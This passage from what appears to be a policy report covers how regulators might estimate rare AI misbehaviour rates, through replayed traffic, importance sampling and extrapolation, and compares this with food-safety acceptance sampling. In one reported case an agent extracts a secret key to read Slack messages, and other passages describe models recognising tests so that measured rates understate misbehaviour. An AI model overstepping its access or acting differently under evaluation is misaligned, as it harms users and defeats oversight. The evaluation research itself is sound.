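Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and outside systems. Giving an unreleased agent access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools' responses. This simulator can use the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network services. In a test on coding work by OpenAI's staff, a judge model was shown a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. When the simulator had all these aids, the judge picked the simulated continuation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none.

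The original conversation is less useful to the simulator when the new agent acts differently from the old one. An agent that breaks into an outside company, as in the Hugging Face attack, may do things that earlier records don't contain, so the simulator has to invent the responses in the cases where their accuracy matters most.

OpenAI used the method to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. The 95% intervals for the flag rates are 0.04% to 0.09% for Astra and 0.11% to 0.17% for Sol, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In one flagged case, a user asked about duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages.

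Models are less likely to recognise a replay than a standard test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from standard tests. Astra's replays were less convincing. Its reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the coding tasks, compared with 0.76% for the original traffic, which came from several models.

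If Astra never misbehaved when it recognised a test, and those tasks were otherwise typical, its true rate of misbehaviour would be about 11% higher than the measured one. The gap would be larger if it mainly recognised tasks on which it was more likely to misbehave. Transformer adds that Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models, so it may recognise tests more often than the figures show. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of test awareness in 41% to 51% of its runs with Astra, depending on the reasoning setting. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those runs were not substantial evidence either way.

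### What outsiders can measure

Outsiders can run the same method on public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of ChatGPT. Across five OpenAI models, 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Predictions from WildChat also identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

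These results are accurate enough to suggest where an authority should look, but too rough to decide a case near a limit. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely connected with agents' work. This is unsurprising, since two thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

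Public data makes it possible to compare companies if they can agree on a grader. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge replies from 15 models by four developers, and they acknowledge that the model may have been "marking its own homework". Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but the concern remains because OpenAI made both models. A regulator would do better to use graders from several developers and have people check a sample of their decisions.

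### Use in a breach finding

Once a model is in use, an authority with access to the traffic can measure the rate directly instead of relying on a forecast. A forecast is more useful as evidence of what the provider knew before release. Under a safeguards rule such as the EU's ban on intimate images, a provider that had registered a forecast of eight prohibited outputs per 100,000 could hardly claim it couldn't have foreseen them. This gives providers a reason not to make forecasts, so the law would have to require them.

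For an act rule, the forecast adds little to an authentic transcript, but the measured rates suggest how many breaches there would be. GPT-5.4's graders flagged sexual content involving minors in 12.3 of every 100,000 replies. At that rate, a service with ten million replies a day would have about 1,230 flags daily. OpenAI's policy differs from criminal law, so the number of legal breaches could be much lower. The simulation also produced about 16 such flagged replies that no user saw, so an act rule would need an exemption for these tests.

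An inspector can check some of the evidence, such as the date of a registered forecast and the statistical tests, without the company's help. Checking the rest requires access to the private traffic. The inspector could then draw a fresh sample, rerun the grader, add known cases to see whether the grader catches them, and read the flagged transcripts. To protect users' privacy, the inspector could do most of this on the company's own computers and take away only the totals.

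Access to the raw counts matters even when a company is honest. Williams and colleagues found that they had registered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7, an error that made their method look better. They disclosed it, but an outsider with only the published forecasts could not have found it. OpenAI already lets outside partners review how it evaluates and interprets risk. To verify a rate, those partners would also need the raw counts and a record of what the company had excluded, preferably from server logs that it could not edit.

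## Estimating behaviours too rare to observe directly

Replaying past traffic can't measure a behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages, and many prohibitions concern acts that everyone hopes are much rarer than that. Researchers can estimate some of these rates by sampling from a modified model or by extrapolating from a small test to a large deployment. These estimates help an authority decide where to look for a breach, but those for the rarest behaviours are mostly unchecked, and software engineers showed in 1993 that ordinary testing can't check them.

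### Asking the same question 10,000 times

The simplest way to find a rare reply is to sample many replies to the same request. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. For each request, they sampled one greedy reply and 10,000 random replies at temperature 1. A judge model decided which replies were harmful.

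| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These results are awkward for an act rule, because the verdict depends on how many replies the tester draws. Olmo-3-7B fails on one request if the tester takes only the greedy reply, but on 56 if the tester draws 10,000 more. Comparisons between developers change too, since Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe after one reply, but Llama fails on more requests after 10,000. A legislature could make verdicts comparable by fixing the number of replies, but that would be close to a rate rule, because models that fail rarely enough would usually pass.

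A model that gives 10,000 harmless replies to a request may still produce a harmful one. By the rule of three, its failure rate for that request could be as high as about three in 10,000, at 95% confidence.

Counting requests with at least one harmful reply also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless replies, 63% of requests would get at least one flag even if the model never gave a harmful reply. The judge must have been more accurate than that on Olmo's replies, because only 17.9% of requests were flagged, which would correspond to about one false flag in 50,000 replies even if every flag was false. If the judge was equally accurate on Llama-3.1-8B's replies, most of the 74% of requests flagged for that model did get a harmful reply.

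### Sampling from a worse model

Direct sampling is wasteful when nearly every reply is a refusal. *Importance sampling*, a standard statistical technique, draws the replies from a variant of the model that misbehaves more often, and then gives each harmful reply a weight to correct for the difference:

estimated rate = (1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*xᵢ*) × *t*(*xᵢ*) / *v*(*xᵢ*)

Here *k* is the number of replies drawn from the variant, *xᵢ* is one of those replies, and *h* is 1 if that reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The real model would write exactly that reply with probability *t*, and the variant would write it with probability *v*. A harmful reply that the variant writes 2,000 times as often as the real model therefore counts as 1/2,000 of an event.

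Suppose a request has only one possible harmful reply. The real model writes it once in 10,000 runs, and the variant writes it once in five, so each occurrence in the variant's runs gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005. In 500 runs of the variant, a tester sees the reply about 100 times, so the weights add up to about 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives about 0.0001, the real model's rate, with a standard error of about 9% of the estimate. With 500 runs of the real model, the tester would have a 95% chance of never seeing the reply, and reaching the same precision would take about 1.25 million runs.

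The saving is smaller in practice, because harmful replies come in many wordings with different weights. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with direct sampling, and could estimate rates near one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method helped most where the behaviour was rarest. It helped more with sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), for example, than with made-up facts, which were more common.

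A badly chosen variant can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose the real model also writes a second harmful reply once in 10,000 runs, which brings the true rate to two in 10,000, and the variant writes that reply no more often than the real model. There is a 95% chance that the second reply won't appear in 500 runs of the variant, and the estimate will then be about half the true rate. In most of the remaining cases, the reply appears once with a weight of 1, and the estimate is about ten times the true rate. The method is correct on average, but a tester who uses it once will usually get a figure that is too low.

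Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 direct replies per request and left out requests that had produced no harmful reply. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about rates far below one in 10,000, although some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion. Their method also requires access to the model's weights, so an outside authority couldn't use it on a commercial model without the company's help.

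### How much the wording matters

The estimate of five in a trillion was for Phi-4's reply to a question about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. When the question instead asked for "ways to belittle someone based on their gender", the estimate rose to 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times as high. Angell and colleagues had another language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, without telling it to get around the safeguards. Rewording often changed the estimate by several orders of magnitude. The gender example is extreme because it compares the original with the most harmful of its 25 rewordings. An estimate as low as five in a trillion could also be far off. But direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful replies sooner.

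Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful replies to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, and its rate for the worst rewording was 19%. If users chose equally among the original and its 25 rewordings, the average rate would be at least 0.7%, even if the other 24 never produced a harmful reply. A developer could test the original question a thousand times, see no harmful replies, and honestly report a clean result for the topic.

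A tester can allow for this by measuring many wordings and predicting how bad the worst of the untested ones will be. Angell and colleagues did this with some success, using 30% of their reworded requests to predict the results for the other 70%. However, they split the requests at random, so nearly every question had rewordings in both groups, and predicting the results for a new topic would be harder.

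### Extrapolating from the worst requests

An earlier method, by Jones and colleagues, uses a small test to predict how likely the worst request in a large deployment is to produce a given behaviour. In their terms, a request's *elicitation probability* is the chance that one run of it produces the behaviour. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability of any request in the deployment, and the *aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one run produces the behaviour when each request is sent once.

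These two risks can be very different. If each of 100,000 requests has a one-in-100,000 chance of success, the worst-query risk is 0.001%, but the aggregate risk is 63%. The aggregate risk matters under an act rule. The worst-query risk is closer to the European Union's test of whether a user can reproduce a prohibited image, because it measures how likely the best available prompt is to succeed.

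The team first converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). It then plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of *n*, where one request in *n* scores at least that high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, predicts that for many kinds of data the top scores will lie close to a straight line. The team fits this line and extends it to larger *n*.

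A straight line means that the exponent of the elicitation probability shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in requests. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the worst has 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, so it would be 2.67 for 10,000 requests and 1.78 for 100,000.

| Number of requests | Success rate of the worst request | Basis |
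|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

No request in the test came close to working reliably, but someone with 100,000 requests to choose from is forecast to find one that usually works at least once in a hundred attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated requests for each. To save computation, they measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions per substance, which they could calculate without sampling responses. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst-query risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test and deployment sizes, 72% were. The forecasts of worst-query risk were too low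 34% of the time, and such underestimates give a developer false confidence.

The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by a factor of thousands on average. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did worse. Its average error was a factor of about 250, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

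The fixed sentence is also a poor proxy for the harm, since a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled real replies and looked for a keyword that useful instructions would contain. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of its runs.

The most serious gap for a breach finding is that the forecasts have no confidence bounds, which an accuser would need. The deployments in the study were also at most a thousand times larger than the tests, so extrapolating from 1,000 test requests to a service with ten million runs a day is a bigger step than any the team checked. The test and deployment requests came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their requests when the first ones fail.

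### Estimates from outside the model, and from inside it

An outside authority will often only be able to send prompts and read replies. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) showed that this is enough to estimate some rare behaviours, even in commercial models. They looked for extremely long replies, which waste computing power. Their method reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones.

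To estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort writes replies of at least 20,000 tokens, the researchers began with 1,000 random prompts. A tenth of these produced replies of at least 878 tokens. The researchers varied those prompts and kept the variations that still reached 878 tokens, until they had a new set of 1,000. A tenth of this set reached 1,719 tokens. They repeated the process, and a tenth of the third set reached 8,118 tokens. About a third of the fourth set reached 20,000. Multiplying the shares (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335) gives an estimate of about one random prompt in 3,000 producing a reply that long. The estimate took 3,700 queries, and the same number of random prompts would have produced only about one such reply.

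Many prohibited acts don't have the intermediate steps that this method needs. A reply can be too long by degrees, but a refusal to give a recipe for nerve gas often doesn't show how close the model came to answering. An authority would need a graded measure of harm, perhaps a judge's score for how much useful detail a reply contains.

The prompts were also artificial strings of tokens, chosen with the help of a second language model. Changing that model changed some estimates by nearly two orders of magnitude. For one Nvidia model, the estimated rate of over-long replies was 54.5% with one source of prompts and 0.9% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against reading their figures as rates in actual use. The figures are better suited to comparing models on the same prompts, though a different source of prompts could change the ranking.

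The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the chance of a catastrophe by studying the calculations inside the network, without finding any input that causes one. Suppose a model would act catastrophically only if 20 internal features were active together, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the chance is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to measure by sampling.

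This calculation assumes that the features are independent. If the same input activates all 20, the chance is one in 100. The research group gives a similar example, in which a method that models a network one layer at a time estimates a probability of 50% for something that always happens. The group also acknowledges that its methods had not yet done better than importance sampling. It aims to tell a harmless model from one that deliberately behaves well during testing, and it expects their rates to differ enough for a rough estimate to be sufficient. These methods are still being researched and couldn't yet support a finding against anyone.

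### What testing cannot prove

Levy and Perl's example of a good numerical limit was aviation's one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, there is about a 10% chance that a system which just meets this limit will fail catastrophically at least once. They think the requirement is reasonable, since an aircraft has many such systems, but they mention that it excludes software faults. The best-known model for an AI rate limit therefore doesn't cover the kind of failure an AI system would have.

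Some required failure rates are so low that nobody could show by testing that software meets them. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

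Each bug a developer removes lowers the failure rate, and Butler and Finelli tried to extrapolate from that decline using data from six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developer would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

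Repairs bring diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose developers needed almost 12 times as much total testing to make the average time between failures 3.6 times as long. In a study of other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of operation. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired program requires a new period without failures. Likewise, the developer of a retrained language model can't simply treat the old model's lack of failures as evidence about the new one.

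Butler and Finelli made an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure drops from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. A company can also test a language model faster than flight software, by running thousands of identical copies at once. The provider with ten million runs a day would need 300 days to collect the three billion clean runs that support a limit of one in a billion.

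A test of that size is feasible, but a grader that wrongly flags one run in 10,000 would raise about 300,000 false flags. Ordinary traffic also contains few skilled attackers. The model may also be obsolete before the test ends. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 in about seven months.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, although another part of the standard accepts that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini found that adding other kinds of evidence, such as good engineering practice, lets engineers validate higher reliability, but still not extremely high reliability.

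### A breach that nobody has seen

Under a rate rule, an authority could in principle find a breach on the basis of an estimate alone, because the rule limits a probability and the estimate is evidence of that probability. Importance sampling provides the strongest evidence of this kind. The investigators have the harmful texts that the variant wrote, and they can calculate how likely the real model is to write each one. The true rate for that prompt is at least the sum of these probabilities, counting each different text once.

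This works well for short outputs, such as a single command that an agent sends to a computer. It fails for long ones because each exact wording is so unlikely. If each token in a 200-token reply had a 50% chance, the whole reply would have a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰. For long replies, the investigators have to rely on the weighted estimate and its margin of error.

That estimate is better evidence for an accuser than for a developer. When the variant misses some kinds of harmful reply, the estimate is usually too low, so one above the limit is hard to dismiss unless it depends on a single reply with a huge weight. An estimate below the limit is weaker evidence of compliance, because it may be low only because of what the variant missed, and a developer could choose a variant that misses many kinds of harmful reply. If estimates are to count in a developer's favour, the authority should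 choose the variant.

Under an act rule, the probability of an act is not itself a breach, but when a service handles enough runs, even a very low rate can make it almost certain that the act has occurred. Suppose the estimated rate is one in a million runs, and the true rate is 50 times lower. At ten million runs a day, there would still be about six events a month on average, and the chance of a month without one would be about 0.25%. The authority could be confident that a breach had happened without knowing when, or who received the output. But it should search the provider's logs before relying on this argument, because if a thorough search finds nothing, the estimate is probably wrong.

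An estimate fits most naturally into a safeguards rule because, like a registered forecast, it shows that the provider could foresee the act, even if no one has ever seen it. It is less clear whether users can reproduce the act. If a prompt has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a prohibited image, users would need about 6,900 attempts for an even chance of getting one.

At that rate, the authority would have a 95% chance of producing the image at least once if it ran the prompt 30,000 times, so it would be careless to impose a fine without trying. At an estimated rate of one in a billion, the same chance would require three billion runs. For behaviour that rare, an authority could reasonably use the estimate to delay a release or demand stronger safeguards, since it can reverse those measures if better evidence arrives. A fine is much harder to justify when the behaviour may never have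 happened.

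## Meat and food testing: acceptance sampling and contamination limits

Food inspectors make binding decisions from very small samples, often five portions per batch. They use *acceptance sampling*, which judges a batch or a process by the number of failures in a sample of fixed size. With samples this small, food laws worded as zero tolerance still let a good deal of contamination through. US meat inspectors acknowledged this more openly by setting a limit on how often a plant's meat could test positive for Salmonella, but a court stopped them from closing a plant that exceeded it.

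### Sample size, acceptance number and the two risks

A sampling plan consists of a sample size *n* and an acceptance number *c*. The inspector tests *n* units and accepts the lot if at most *c* of them fail. If a share *p* of the units in a large lot is bad, the chance of acceptance is

Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *pᵏ* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* = 0, 1, …, *c*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* units fail. With *c* = 0, only (1 − *p*)ⁿ remains, the chance that every tested unit is good.

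A plan's *operating characteristic curve* plots the chance that a lot passes against *p*. An ideal plan would pass every lot within the limit and fail every other lot, but this would require testing every unit. Smaller samples give a sloping curve. The producer's risk (failing a good lot) and the consumer's risk (passing a bad one) both depend on which rates the regulator calls acceptable and unacceptable.

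The table shows how often a lot or plant would pass under three plans from food law.

| Share of bad units | 5 samples, none may fail | 30 samples, none may fail | 53 samples, up to 5 may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 77% | 21% | 95% |
| 7.5% | 68% | 10% | 80% |
| 10% | 59% | 4% | 56% |
| 15% | 44% | 0.8% | 17% |
| 20% | 33% | 0.1% | 3% |

When a fifth of the units are bad, the plan with five samples passes ten times as many lots as the plan that allows five failures, even though it sounds much stricter. It also fails one lot in 20 when only 1% of the units are bad, while the larger plan fails almost none. A regulator who wants to be hard on bad producers and fair to good ones needs a larger sample, and can then accept some failures.

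Industry has standard tables of such plans. *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization, is the current version. It starts from an *acceptance quality limit*, the worst average quality that the buyer will tolerate from the process. Its stated purpose is to use the "economic and psychological pressure" of rejected lots to keep producers within that limit, while capping the consumer's risk of accepting "the occasional poor lot". The scheme therefore works mainly through its effect on the producer over many lots. This makes it better suited to screws than to nerve gas recipes, where the purpose of the law is to prevent the occasional poor lot.

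### Zero tolerance in European food law

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 2073/2005* (2005) applies an act rule to many foods. For foods such as ice cream, raw-milk cheese and pre-cut fruit, the Salmonella sampling plan is *n* = 5 and *c* = 0. If a laboratory finds Salmonella in any of the five 25-gram portions, the business must withdraw or recall the batch.

In practice, this rule allows some rate of contamination. A batch with Salmonella in 10% of its portions passes 59% of the time, and the test catches 95% of batches only when the contaminated share reaches 45%. For dried infant formula, the plan requires 30 samples, which is enough to catch 95% of batches with 9.5% of portions contaminated. Both plans use the word "absence", but how much contamination each can miss depends on its sample size.

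The amount of food in each portion matters too. In 2010, the portion for minced poultry meant for cooking rose from 10 to 25 grams, while the number of positives allowed stayed at zero. Suppose a batch contains an average of one bacterium per kilogram, scattered at random, and the laboratory never misses one. All five portions would test clean 95% of the time at 10 grams each, and 88% of the time at 25 grams each. Likewise, a longer AI test run is more likely to include a breach at the same breach rate.

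*Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/2895* (2024), a later amendment by the European Commission, replaced "absence in 25 g" with the more accurate "not detected in 25 g" for Listeria, a bacterium with a high fatality rate, in ready-to-eat foods where it can grow. A producer who has shown the authority that Listeria will not exceed 100 colony-forming units per gram (a count of live bacteria) before the use-by date has to meet only that limit. For other producers, any detection in the five samples fails the batch. The 2005 regulation already made this distinction, but applied the stricter test only until the food left the producer's control. Since 1 July 2026, the stricter test has also covered food already in shops. An AI law could similarly apply an act rule by default and a rate rule to providers that can demonstrate control.

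The 2005 regulation also contains rate rules, which it calls process hygiene criteria. A slaughterhouse collects 50 carcass samples over ten sessions, and the original limits allowed Salmonella in two samples from cattle, five from pigs and seven from chickens and turkeys. A slaughterhouse that exceeds its limit must improve its hygiene but doesn't have to withdraw the meat. Regulators can tighten such limits gradually. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1495* (2017) allowed 20 chicken samples in 50 to exceed a set level of Campylobacter, another cause of food poisoning, then 15 from 2020 and 10 from 2025.

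Some criteria combine a tolerance for borderline samples with a limit that no sample may exceed. Up to two of five minced meat samples may contain between 50 and 500 *E. coli* per gram, but a single sample above 500 makes the result unsatisfactory. A similar rule for AI could allow a low rate of borderline replies but none of the worst kind.

EU food law also presumes that an entire batch is unsafe if one sample is, unless a detailed assessment finds no evidence that the rest is unsafe. An authority could likewise presume that a model version is non-compliant after one prohibited act, and let the provider rebut this with data on the behaviour rate.

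### The American Salmonella standard

The US Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) made a rate rule central to its meat reforms. Its *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996) required plants to write and follow a hazard-control plan, which is a safeguards rule. FSIS then tested the meat for Salmonella to check whether the plans worked.

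FSIS set each Salmonella limit at the national average for the product, which ranged from 1% of samples for steers and heifers to 49.9% for ground turkey. It admitted that it had no scientific basis for calling any of these levels safe. It argued that every plant could reach the average because many already had, and it expected to lower the limits as the industry improved. An AI regulator could also start from the industry average, without first agreeing on a safe rate. The weakness of this approach is that an industry that performs badly gets a lenient limit. A plant could sell ground turkey with Salmonella in nearly half its samples and still comply.

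FSIS chose *n* and *c* so that a plant exactly at its limit would pass about 80% of the time. For ground beef, this gave 53 samples, of which at most five could be positive. A plant at twice the limit, with 15% of its meat contaminated, would pass 17% of the time. The test is much weaker for products in which contamination is rare.

| Product | Limit | Samples | Positives allowed | Passes at the limit | Passes at twice the limit |
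|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers and heifers | 1.0% | 82 | 1 | 80% | 51% |
| Cows and bulls | 2.7% | 58 | 2 | 79% | 39% |
| Ground beef | 7.5% | 53 | 5 | 80% | 17% |
| Broiler chickens | 20.0% | 51 | 12 | 79% | 1% |

All four plans are about equally fair to a plant at the limit. But an inspector will almost always catch a chicken plant at twice its limit, and will miss a steer plant at twice its limit half the time, despite taking more samples. A test's power depends on how many failures the inspector can expect to see, which is about ten at the chicken limit and less than one at the steer limit. AI behaviours are usually much rarer than failures at either limit.

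A plant could stay open after failing one set. After a second failure, it had to revise its hazard plan, and after a third, FSIS would suspend inspection, which stops production because nobody may sell uninspected meat. FSIS calculated that a plant at the limit had less than a 1% chance of failing three sets in a row, so the rule protected plants from closing through bad luck. But it also let some plants over the limit stay open. A ground beef plant at twice the limit that changed nothing would fail all three sets only 56% of the time.

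### When one positive is enough

The same agency applied an act rule to *E. coli* O157:H7, a strain that can cause kidney failure. Since 1994 it has treated ground beef containing the strain as *adulterated*, the legal term for food that nobody may sell, so a lot cannot be sold after one positive test. But the Salmonella standard applied "to establishments, not to individual products", and meat from a failed set could still be sold.

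US law treats Salmonella and E. coli O157:H7 differently partly because of how people cook meat. In *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2001), the Fifth Circuit explained that Salmonella does not by itself make meat adulterated, because normal cooking destroys it. Heat also kills O157:H7, but when the industry challenged the 1994 policy, a federal court in Texas noted that many Americans eat hamburgers rare. The choice between an act rule and a rate rule therefore depended partly on whether something after the sale would usually prevent the harm. On this reasoning, a rate rule could cover an AI system giving instructions that are useless without a rare ingredient, but not an agent's attack on a hospital network.

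A rule that counts a single occurrence as a breach doesn't guarantee that inspectors will find it. If 1% of the portions in a lot contain E. coli O157:H7 and a laboratory tests 60 portions, it will miss the contamination 55% of the time. In January 2003, scientific advisers to the European Commission concluded that a standard for finished products was unlikely to meaningfully reduce the risk from the O157 group. So the Commission set no such limit in 2005 and relied on hygiene along the food chain.

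### Supreme Beef

Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas beef-grinding company, failed the Salmonella standard three times. In the first set of tests, which began in November 1998, 47% of its samples were positive, against a limit of 7.5%. In the second set, in 1999, 20.8% were positive, which corresponds to 11 of 53 samples. A plant at the limit would match or exceed that result only about once in 600 sets. Five weeks into the third set, FSIS told the company that it would fail again.

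The company disputed the second result because its own tests of parallel samples found only 7.5%. If it also took 53 samples, four were positive. Two independent sets of samples from the same meat would differ by at least as much as these two did about 9% of the time, so the disagreement proves little about either laboratory. When FSIS moved to withdraw its inspectors in October 1999, the company sued. It filed for bankruptcy in 2000, while the government's appeal was pending.

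In December 2001, the Fifth Circuit ruled for Supreme Beef. The law treats meat as adulterated if a plant prepares it under "insanitary conditions" that may have "rendered" it injurious to health. The judges read "rendered" to mean that the harmful change must happen inside the plant. The company said it had bought contaminated trimmings, and the government didn't dispute this. FSIS had tested only the finished meat, so it couldn't tell from its results whether the contamination came from the plant or its suppliers.

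The government replied that grinding spreads Salmonella from infected meat to clean meat. The court answered that the standard didn't measure this spread, because FSIS had no baseline for the incoming meat. It added that spreading Salmonella could not make meat legally injurious anyway. The judges said the standard was invalid because it regulated the purchase of raw materials, though the Los Angeles Times' *Appeals Court Says USDA Exceeded Its Authority With Food Safety Tests* (2001) attributed the ruling to Salmonella being less dangerous than O157:H7.

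The court objected to what was inferred from the sampling, not to the sampling itself. The statute prohibited insanitary conditions, and a high rate of positives could have another cause. The same problem could arise in an AI case. Suppose a company builds a tutoring service on another developer's model, and the service gives out prohibited instructions once in 10,000 runs. If the law punishes inadequate safeguards, the company can blame the model it bought. An authority could respond by testing the model with and without the company's prompts and filters, which would provide the baseline that FSIS lacked. A legislature could also avoid the problem by making the rate itself the breach.

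### After the ruling

USDA continued testing. According to Food Engineering's *USDA to continue testing for Salmonella*, two failed sets would now trigger an in-depth review of a plant's safety systems. The Salmonella rate had become a reason to investigate, and any finding of a breach would have to rest on what inspectors found in that review. The Consumer Federation of America (2015) concluded that the case had weakened FSIS's power to enforce its rules.

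The trade magazine The National Provisioner describes a later FSIS proposal to allow beef plants two positives in their latest 48 samples and to post online whether each plant met the standard. A plant with 7.5% contamination would pass that test 29% of the time, compared with 80% under the 1996 plan for ground beef.

In August 2024, FSIS proposed to declare some raw poultry adulterated, which would have let it keep those products off the market. The criteria were a Salmonella threshold of 10 colony-forming units per gram and the presence of the most virulent types, according to CIDRAP's *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry*. FSIS withdrew the proposal on 25 April 2025 (FSIS, 2025). In its *Constituent Update* (2025), the agency cited the public comments and said it would consider whether to update its existing poultry standards instead.

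### Openly tolerated defects

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most other food, publishes *defect action levels*, the amounts of filth at which it will treat a product as adulterated. The level for peanut butter is an average of 30 insect fragments per 100 grams. For chocolate, it is an average of 60 fragments per 100 grams across six samples, or 90 in any one sample. The FDA says it sets these levels because nobody can economically grow and process food entirely free of harmless natural defects.

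The public seems to accept these limits, which suggests that a government can admit to tolerating some violations. But insect fragments in peanut butter are unpleasant and rarely dangerous, and the public would react very differently to a published allowance for child abuse images.

Two of the FDA's supporting rules would be useful for AI. A manufacturer with poor hygiene can be in breach even when contamination in its product is below the action level. Manufacturers may not blend a bad lot with a clean one to bring the average down. An AI provider could do the equivalent by adding harmless traffic to the reference distribution, and a rate rule should forbid that too.

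### A test plan for an AI model

Suppose a regulator decides that an assistant may give working instructions for chlorine gas in at most one in 10,000 runs that ask for them. The regulator writes a large collection of such requests, keeps them secret and draws 100,000 different ones at random. The provider's complete deployment, including its filters, answers each request once. People read every reply that a grader flags as suspicious. The deployment passes if they confirm at most four violations, so *n* = 100,000 and *c* = 4.

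At the legal limit, the expected number of violations is ten, and the deployment passes 3% of the time, which is the consumer's risk. If the regulator regards a fifth of the limit as good performance, the producer's risk is 5%. The table compares this plan with one that has the same consumer's risk but uses a smaller sample and allows no violations.

| True rate per 100,000 runs | Passes with *n* = 100,000, *c* = 4 | Passes with *n* = 35,000, *c* = 0 |
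|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 70% |
| 2 | 95% | 50% |
| 5 | 44% | 17% |
| 10 (the limit) | 3% | 3% |
| 20 | under 0.01% | 0.1% |

The zero-failure plan needs about a third as many runs, but it rejects half of the deployments whose breach rate is one-fifth of the legal limit. A regulator might still prefer it for political reasons, because the regulator would never have to certify a system it had just seen break the rule.

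Both plans put the burden of proof on the provider. FSIS did the opposite by letting a plant at the limit pass 80% of the time. A similar rule for the AI test would accept up to 12 violations in 100,000 runs, so a deployment at the limit would pass 79% of the time and one at twice the limit would pass 4% of the time.

The regulator also has to restrict retests. A deployment at the limit has a 3% chance of passing a single test, but if the provider could submit it ten times, it would have a 26% chance of passing at least once. The 3% figure also holds only if the people and the grader find every violation. If they miss half, a deployment at the limit passes 44% of the time.

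### Where the comparison with food fails

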